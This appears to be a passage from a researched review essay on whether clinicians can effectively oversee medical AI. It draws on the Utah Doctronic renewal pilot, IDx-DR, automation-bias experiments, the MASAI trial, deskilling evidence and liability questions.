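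Automated checks can react sooner. If a detector normally flags 11% of scans and the share drops to 6% in the weeks after a new scanner arrives, a simple program can raise the alarm without identifying which results are wrong. It cannot distinguish a failing detector from a month with fewer true cases, so the alarm has to reach a person who can suspend the software while somebody investigates. The hospital also needs another way to read the scans during the suspension, and a hospital that has cut its overnight radiologists no longer has one.

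All this takes statisticians, computing staff and money. The Regulatory Review reports that many smaller and underfunded hospitals lack support staff and cannot meet these demands without turning to their clinicians. In such a hospital, institutional oversight could fall to the same tired doctors and add committee meetings to their work. That is a good argument for central testing and shared monitoring, and for making vendors pay for much of it. It is also a reason to doubt that moving oversight to the institution will protect patients everywhere.

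### Where there is no supervisor

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that making the physician ultimately responsible poorly reflects modern medicine, partly because physicians are often ineffective at the task and partly because they are often absent. Their absence is harder to fix through better design. AI could most help patients who cannot see a specialist, but if an ophthalmologist must check every result from a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work, the tool can only help patients who already have access to one. Matthias noticed the same problem in 2004 with his program for finding cancer cells. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who don't otherwise favour autonomy, agree that oversight models which assume a clinician is always available are unrealistic in many poorer countries and may add to the risk there.

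Price's argument requires the AI to be better than what the patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or nothing, but not better than a specialist. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make a different argument in *JAMA*, that human review worsens the results of a superior AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030, according to Medical Economics. One of them, Vinod Khosla, is a technology investor. Even if clinicians turned out to be excellent reviewers, Price's argument would still apply where no clinician was available.

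The best objection to relying on a supervising clinician comes from Price's earlier work. In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), Price pointed out that developers typically train medical AI in well-resourced settings such as academic medical centres. Its recommendations may not suit a rural clinic with different patients and equipment, and because the software is opaque, staff there may not notice. The AI is therefore most likely to go wrong in the places that have no one to supervise it.

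He proposes testing AI systems under the conditions in which they would work alone. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate how AI performs with minimal help from clinicians, including in settings with little medical expertise, and wants experts to audit random samples once a product is in use. Where clinicians remain involved in the meantime, he would give them limited, clearly defined tasks. Testing for autonomy is sound as long as the tests take place in the clinics that lack specialists. A trial at a university hospital, with trained photographers and new cameras, would not address his own objection.

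### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. The condition can cause blindness but often has no symptoms until it is advanced, so people with diabetes need regular checks. Staff in a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures. The software then gives a decision either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

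The FDA relied on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, much the kind of setting Price has in mind. Of the 819 patients in the final analysis, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected it in 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). It also cleared 25 patients who needed a specialist, about 4% of everyone it cleared. That would be alarming in a test for bleeding in the brain, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch many of the missed cases.

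The authorisation was also narrow. It excluded patients who had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or had already received certain eye treatments. Because the software screens for only one disease, the FDA still advised patients to have complete eye examinations at 40 and at 60. The company later renamed the product LumineticsCore. The FDA has since cleared competing autonomous systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

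Accuracy alone does not show that patients benefit. Imagine a district with 1,000 diabetic patients, 240 of whom have more than mild retinopathy, roughly the proportion in the trial. If 40% of all the patients see an eye specialist each year and the specialist never misses the disease, the specialist finds 96 cases. Autonomous software, applied to everyone, would flag about 210 of the 240 and raise 80 false alarms. But only the specialist can treat the disease, and if 40% of the flagged patients kept their appointments, the specialist would see 84 patients with disease, fewer than the 96 seen without the software. The software increases that number only if more than about 46% of flagged patients go. This seems likely, because a warning that something is wrong with your eyes is a strong reason to keep an appointment, but patients may still wait for treatment if the specialist has too few appointments.

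### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah went beyond images and agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the pilot's term at 12 months. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and the list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

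In the first of the pilot's three phases, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, according to *JAMA Health Forum*'s *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic then plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it started, so doctors were still reviewing every renewal in the best-known American trial of autonomous prescribing.

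Doctronic's results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarises, come from the company's own doctors and a small sample. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first doctor agreed with 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Escalate to a doctor | 280 | Doctors agreed with 193 and thought 87 overly cautious |

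A second doctor reviewed the contested renewals and usually saw no need for more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 that neither approved. This count is generous because it ignores one doctor's doubt whenever the other approved. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily spot a question it had failed to ask. Agreement between doctors and software also doesn't measure whether patients did well.

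According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit and has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had escalated too cautiously. That tuning could also turn some of the 193 justified escalations into renewals, and after the first phase a doctor would see only a sample of those renewals.

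The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to ask for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Its main clinical argument, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, is that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined the next day, noting that a doctor reviewed every refill in the first phase. That answer was reasonable in April, but it relies on the doctor's review, which the pilot is supposed to make unnecessary.

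The office's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) gives a better defence. Doctronic relies mainly on pharmacy dispensing records, so it may miss a recent kidney test or hospital stay. But the memorandum points out that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider. The office therefore wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment, but not to refuse renewals to those who declined.

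The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor who lacks the full record can still examine the patient, while a text-based AI cannot, and missing test results matter most in chronic disease. The memorandum proposes taking the heart-rhythm drug flecainide off the list and removing a malpractice disclaimer from the company's terms. Before renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools and signs of bleeding inside the skull. Any positive answer would send the request to a doctor, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. Clinicians would no longer have to approve each renewal. For a stable patient, periodic examinations are probably a better use of a doctor's time than approving the 30-day refills in between.

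### The clinician's defenders

Defenders of the clinician point out that institutional oversight measures error rates across many patients, whereas a doctor can assess each patient individually. In the audit of cleared head scans, the hospital would find about 6 of the 58 missed bleeds and learn a good deal about its detector, but nobody would call back the other 52 patients. Crootof and colleagues describe software that calculates the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The calculation could pass every audit and still be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusion, a problem that a doctor who knows her patient would see at once.

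This is the strongest reply to the first group of critics, and it is a reason to keep clinical checks and add institutional ones. But it applies only to a clinician who considers the individual patient. A covering doctor who clears forty renewal requests between appointments doesn't know which patient is a Jehovah's Witness either. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. It would have to show that the physicians providing that oversight consider the patient and not only the request.

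Autonomous systems pose a different problem because tests can miss rare cases. If one head scan in 10,000 has a feature that confuses the detector, a test on 4,000 scans has about a two-in-three chance of including none. Moscow's 439,542 scans would include about 44. A radiologist may at least notice that such a scan is odd, but software can pass it to a person only if its designers have given it a way to detect the oddity.

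Tests can also fail for ordinary cases if they leave out the people who will use the system. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of AI assistants for the general public. The assistants did well on benchmarks and with simulated patients, but those results did not predict how poorly people would do when using them. Utah's blood-thinner questions could have the same problem. A patient who has black stools but blames her iron tablets may answer "no", and a doctor or pharmacist who knows her might ask again. Price could accept this, since the remedy is to test with real patients in real clinics, but such tests make the evidence he needs slower and more expensive to collect.

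The dignity argument doesn't depend on test results. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which human involvement is itself a form of respect, from a weaker one, in which it matters because a human can hear the patient's side or reconsider the decision. An institution could satisfy much of the weaker version, but not the strong one, with a good appeals process and staff whom patients can reach by telephone. In *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article, Tamar Tavory of Bar-Ilan University and a co-author argue that medicine is also a domain of dependence, in which patients are often anxious, confused or reliant on someone else's judgment. They consider notice, transparency and a human somewhere in the process necessary but not sufficient.

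The dignity argument has little force against an eye test, which leaves the treatment to a specialist, but a prescription renewal is a harder case. The doctor who first prescribed the drug made a judgment about this patient, and a machine that extends the prescription by 30 days is arguably carrying out that judgment. That is much harder to argue after two years of automatic renewals, during which the patient has aged, changed jobs and perhaps changed her mind about the side effects.

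## Whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

Defenders and critics of clinician supervision disagree partly about how often clinicians correct the machine's errors, which researchers can measure. Real errors are too scattered to study easily, so most experimenters give clinicians old images or written cases with deliberately incorrect advice and measure how much worse their answers get. Bad advice consistently made the answers much worse, but the experiments took place in conditions quite unlike a hospital.

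### Wrong advice and missing flags

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the readers took to be a new AI product. No such product existed. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, so that the readers would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the readers chose the right category:

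| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was right, all three groups still chose a different category about a fifth of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. On these figures, the least experienced readers would have scored about 62%, and the most experienced about 71%, which is roughly one percentage point better than accepting every suggestion.

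These percentages can't be taken as rates for a real screening programme, because the fake system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they might also miss a larger share of the errors, because people are worse at finding rare mistakes.

For the head scan, the more worrying error is a bleed that the software fails to flag. The closest match is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The study is very small, and the researchers chose a set with unusually many AI errors. Still, of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

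Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's output helps them catch its errors. In their randomised study of 457 clinicians, some received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Sánchez suggests this is because most such explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Also, when the software misses a bleed on a head scan, it has no region to highlight.

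### Is it automation bias?

*Automation bias* means trusting a machine too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, that seems to show this bias even in doctors with AI training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included evaluating their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

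Doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average score on those cases must have been about 62%. That is a large drop, but it also means that doctors often reasoned well despite the bad advice.

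Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A doctor who receives a wrong blood result will also do worse, but that does not show a bias towards laboratories. To demonstrate automation bias, the trial would have had to show that the doctors believed the advice because it came from a machine, or that they set aside evidence they would otherwise have used. It had no group that worked without advice, and no group that received the same errors from a colleague.

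Another experiment in Sánchez's review compared the two sources by giving physicians the same incorrect advice and attributing it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, which supports the objection. The eye-tracking study is harder to dismiss, because the same readers found more of the cancers without AI, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted a human colleague who marked nothing.

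Giving the doctor's mistake a different name doesn't help the patient, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy and perhaps how the law applies, since the EU's AI Act refers specifically to automation bias. If doctors overrate machines, warnings and training should help. If they give ordinary weight to an adviser that is usually right, as the deferential radiologist did, a general warning will mostly make them reject more good advice. They would need some sign of which outputs are doubtful.

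Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training works, only that this course did not remove the problem.

### A system that gets worse

Hospitals also rely on clinicians to notice when software that used to work begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. With an AI's help, 48 participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, after being told that the system was 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a mismatched visual trace from a different recording.

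Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They sometimes overruled the failing AI, so they were more accurate than it was, but in the last three blocks they were less accurate than people working unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers explicitly asked about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. In a task with two possible answers, a user who realises that an AI is always wrong can get every answer right by reversing the AI's, but very few participants can have done this.

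The participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the machine. Half of them recorded a classification before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided classifications stayed about the same throughout, but these participants' confidence in them fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own hearing.

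Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and nearly half of the sample had no professional experience. They report that experience made no difference to the results, but with just 11 experienced physicians, only a very large difference would have shown up. The collapse was also much faster than most real ones, and the participants had no patient to examine and no colleagues who might have noticed the same thing.

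A well-known case from the United States suggests that the problem also occurs in hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis in patients' electronic records, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors probably knew that many alerts were false, but they would have found it much harder to connect the missed cases with the software, because a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks like any other patient with sepsis.

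### Judging first, warning signals and delayed approval

One common remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. But the procedure showed no benefit in the heart-sound study, where half of the participants had to judge first. In the final block, these participants got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance.

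Participants who judged first gave initial answers that were more often right, then changed them. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, almost never revised a first reading. This may be because the radiologists were specialists doing their own job, while the heart-sound participants rated their skill with a stethoscope as middling. If so, judging first protects clinicians who trust their own reading but does much less for a trainee on a night shift, who probably needs the protection more.

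A more promising remedy is to tell clinicians when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

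Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial also can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light raised the scores. The light seems more likely, since only the light distinguished one recommendation from another.

The nudge is in effect a second opinion from other models. The idea is sensible, but the trial probably overstates how well it works, because the researchers planted the errors, and three independent models have a fair chance of spotting a planted error. When a model makes a mistake without such interference, the others may make the same one, because they were trained on much of the same material. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would have less reason than before to look further.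 A trial using the model's natural mistakes would be a better test.

In the 2025 study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic AI, the AI took the patient's history, and a physician later authorised the advice before the patient received it. This gives the physician a definite point at which to stop an error, and she can choose to review the advice when she isn't also holding a conversation. The arrangement suits a clinic better than an emergency department, where a patient with a bleed cannot wait until the afternoon for a review. As with Utah's prescription renewals, the physician also depends on the AI to have asked the right questions.

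### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no clear evidence that doctors and an AI together do better than either alone, though a team might do so even if the clinician misses many of the AI's errors. The study tested 50 American doctors on up to six complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 and their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit from access to GPT-4 remains possible.

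Doctors who could use GPT-4, which scored 92% on its own, did about as well as doctors without it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the doctors had no set procedure for using it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues similarly write in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that early studies mostly treated AI as a tool rather than an active collaborator. The Goh trial is therefore weak evidence about what a well-designed team of doctors and AI could do today.

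The wider literature gives the worry some support, however. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved results only when the people were better at the task than the model. The service also reports that people showed an aversion to algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, most strongly when they had a lot of expertise. Together with the mammography experiment, this means that experts may be better than novices at resisting wrong advice but also more inclined to resist right advice. A hospital can't assume that putting its most senior doctor in charge of the software will improve results.

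The early part of the heart-sound study fits this pattern. When the AI was still right 90% of the time, its human supervisors lowered accuracy to 81%. The evidence on language models is less clear. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis of human collaboration with these models, which found potential benefits for some tasks but considerable uncertainty about most outcomes.

Comparisons with "AI alone" also tend to favour the machine, because someone has already done part of the doctor's work. A written case contains the findings that its author thought worth including. A patient who has just hit her head may be confused, and a doctor or nurse has to find out that she takes blood thinners. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice by including unstructured records from a real emergency department when they compared a language model with physicians (JMIR discusses the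 study with Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston). The model did better, but people who had seen the patients still wrote the records. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the researchers noted that bedside assessment and image interpretation remain difficult for current systems, and asked for prospective trials before deployment.

So the experiments give fairly good reason to doubt that a doctor improves on a superior AI by rereading the same information. They provide much less evidence about doctors who bring information of their own, as doctors usually would.

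### Trials with real patients

Most of this research uses written cases. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, one review found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in medicine. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. The evidence is better for other kinds of AI, and the best of it comes from breast screening in Sweden.

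The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them. This arrangement divided the work between the software and the radiologists rather than having the radiologists check a finished result, because the risk score determined how many of them read each woman's images.

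| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The cancers found between screenings matter most for safety, because they include those the readers missed. There were slightly fewer of these with AI, which could be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse. Sánchez notes that the trial did not examine deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Some of the extra cancers may be of that kind.

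MASAI shows that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can do at least as well as standard double reading with far less work. It supports having two radiologists read suspicious mammograms and one read the rest. It does not report how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI reading alone. A hospital therefore could not rely on it to justify letting software clear normal head scans.

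AI also directs doctors' attention during colonoscopy. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, software marked possible growths on the screen. Doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In stroke care, software that detected blocked arteries on CT and messaged the team cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes in a trial of 243 patients, but the trial was too small to tell whether patients recovered better.

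A hypothesis from Sánchez would explain why these results are more encouraging than Goh and colleagues'. It holds that a doctor can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but it fits the evidence reasonably well, and a flagged bleed on a head scan is clearly one of the easy cases.

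For language models, the closest evidence comes from the Kenyan clinics. The harmful recommendations there should be weighed against the 118 visits in which an existing risk to the patient was fully removed. A later trial in 9,691 patients found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model. This is reassuring about gross harm, but two weeks is a short time and most primary care patients recover from most conditions, so the trial might have missed occasional serious mistakes.

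### What happens to the clinician's skill

Clinicians need their own skills to catch the AI's mistakes, and using the AI may erode those skills. The earliest direct evidence of this that Sánchez's search found is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for finding growths during colonoscopy, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 such procedures (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

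The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was not randomised. If doctors preferred to use the software on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer of them for reasons unrelated to the doctors' skill. The fall remained after adjusting for differences between patients, but those adjustments could only cover differences in the records. The study also doesn't show whether the change lasts.

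Even if the loss is real, a department could still find more adenomas overall, because it finds more when the software is on. If we combine the 14-point gain in Repici and colleagues' trial with the 6-point loss in Poland, the department would find fewer adenomas overall only if it did more than about 70% of its procedures without the software. This is a very rough guide, because the two studies had different patients and doctors.

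Average performance is the wrong measure for oversight, because a supervising clinician is there for the cases the software gets wrong and the days when it is out of service. An endoscopist who has become less able to spot abnormalities will do worse in those situations, while the department's overall figures continue to look good. The same could happen to radiologists who spend several years approving drafts about bleeding. It could happen more easily to trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

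Schlicker and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from judging a case before seeing the software's output, but they suggest that doing so may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. A hospital could also schedule regular sessions without the software and compare results, to find out whether its clinicians are losing skill before it spends money on a remedy.

### What hospitals do after installation

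If clinicians overlook many errors, someone else has to look for them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The finding deserves some caution because Yesil's post does not name the review, and a published study can omit arrangements that the hospital has in place.

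Other evidence suggests that some hospitals do monitor their AI, but unevenly. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after implementing it in 2024, although most of these could not continuously check for a decline in performance. In Britain, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between its clinicians and a fracture detector during deployment, then built a checklist based partly on what it learned. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025) offers a template for health systems that want to start monitoring.

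Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust monitoring, and presents a system that estimates how uncertain a bleed detector's result is on a head scan. The system could warn the radiologist about a doubtful result while she has the scan open, and show the hospital whether the detector is getting worse over time. The warning resembles the traffic light in the Pakistani trial, and has the same weakness if the monitor and the detector tend to fail on the same scans. Tracking the detector's performance is less vulnerable to this problem, because even an imperfect monitor may reveal a change.

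### A trial that could settle it

None of these studies compares the arrangements a hospital has to choose between. For head scans, a decisive trial would need three groups of hospitals. In one, radiologists would read scans without AI. In another, they would review every scan with the AI's output. In the third, the AI would report the scans it classified as clearly normal and send the rest to a radiologist. Independent experts would read a random sample of all the scans in each group, and the researchers would follow patients long enough to count delayed treatment, disability and deaths.

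Such a trial would be large but possible. Distinguishing a 5% rate of missed bleeds from a 3% rate would take roughly 1,500 patients with bleeding per group, or about 17,000 scans if 9% of scans show a bleed. Differences between hospitals would raise that number. Moscow's three products processed more than eight times as many scans as all three groups would need, in under three years. Showing a difference in deaths would take many more patients, so missed and late diagnoses would have to be the main outcome. The third group would also need a safeguard, such as a radiologist reading the cleared scans within a day or so, and the researchers would have to count any bleed the radiologist found as missed by the AI.

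The trial should also directly measure how often radiologists catch the software's errors. With the radiologists' consent, researchers could add old scans with known bleeds to the reading queue, some correctly flagged and some missing a flag, and withdraw each scan after the radiologist had reported it. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, using images of weapons. Because no current patient is involved, the researchers can include as many errors as they need, provided that errors remain rare enough for the radiologists to behave normally. Scheduled weeks without the software would show whether the radiologists' unaided skill was declining. The vendor will probably have updated the software before the results appear, but hospitals could repeat the test with old scans after each update at little cost.

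If the AI that cleared scans alone missed no more bleeds than AI with radiologist review, those hospitals would no longer have a safety reason to have a radiologist read every cleared scan. If AI with review did clearly better, Emanuel and his co-authors would be wrong about this task, at least for the software in the trial. If radiologists without AI did as well as either, the hospitals could avoid the licence fee.

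## Who is blamed and who pays when an overseen system harms a patient

Some errors that clinicians overlook will injure patients, and those patients or their families will want an explanation and often compensation. According to the accountability argument, human oversight gives them a clinician who can answer for the decision. But the person blamed may not be the one who pays, and neither may have been able to prevent the injury.

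### The human nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to control. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open but appeared closed on the control panel, where a light showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, but public discussion focused more on them than on the automation that had left them out of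 practice.

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, meaning people who absorb legal responsibility for it. In the usual arrangement, software makes a recommendation and a doctor decides. They thought this could reduce the doctor's role to quickly checking the output while leaving her legally accountable for it. The term is narrower than "moral crumple zone", which covers blame of every kind, including from colleagues and newspapers.

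A hospital can turn its doctors into liability sinks without meaning to. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that increases its doctors' workload because checking the software's results is quick. If a doctor misses an error, the doctor's liability can partly shield both the manufacturer and the clinic that designed the workflow.

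Whether the doctor herself pays depends on where she works. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, confirms in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI. They apply even if an employee used AI in a way the hospital had not approved, but they do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. A radiologist employed by an NHS hospital would therefore rarely pay damages herself. Her professional regulator could still investigate her, and she might believe for years that she had killed someone. Doctors in private practice, who arrange their own indemnity or insurance, have more to lose financially.

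### Liable for following, liable for overriding

The Medical Protection Society, which gives doctors legal support and usually calls itself Medical Protection, published a report in June 2026 called *Closing the AI Liability Gap*. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes its description of the clinician's position. A doctor who rejects an appropriate output may face allegations of negligence if the patient comes to harm, but one who follows an inappropriate output becomes the obvious target for a claim. With the head scan, there are four ways for the radiologist to get into trouble:

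| Software reports | Radiologist reports | Truth | Possible harm | The patient's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Treatment comes too late | She trusted the software instead of reading the scan |
| Bleed | No bleed | Bleed | Treatment comes too late | The software found the bleed and she dismissed it |
| Bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Doctors withhold a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke | She accepted a false alarm |
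| No bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Doctors withhold a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke | She overruled a correct result |

The second case probably carries the most legal risk for the radiologist. If she dismisses a flag and misses a bleed, the patient's lawyer can show the court a time-stamped record that the software detected it. When a radiologist misses a bleed without AI, experts can disagree about whether a careful reader would have seen it.

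In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had used no AI, in others the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had found it.

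For the missed bleed, about 56% of respondents sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had missed it too, and 73% when the AI had found it. The figures for the missed cancer were about 65%, 64% and 79%. So disagreeing with a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defense, while agreeing with a wrong one didn't clearly help it compared with using no AI. Telling some respondents how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist. A juror who knows that many of the software's flags are false can understand why someone might dismiss one.

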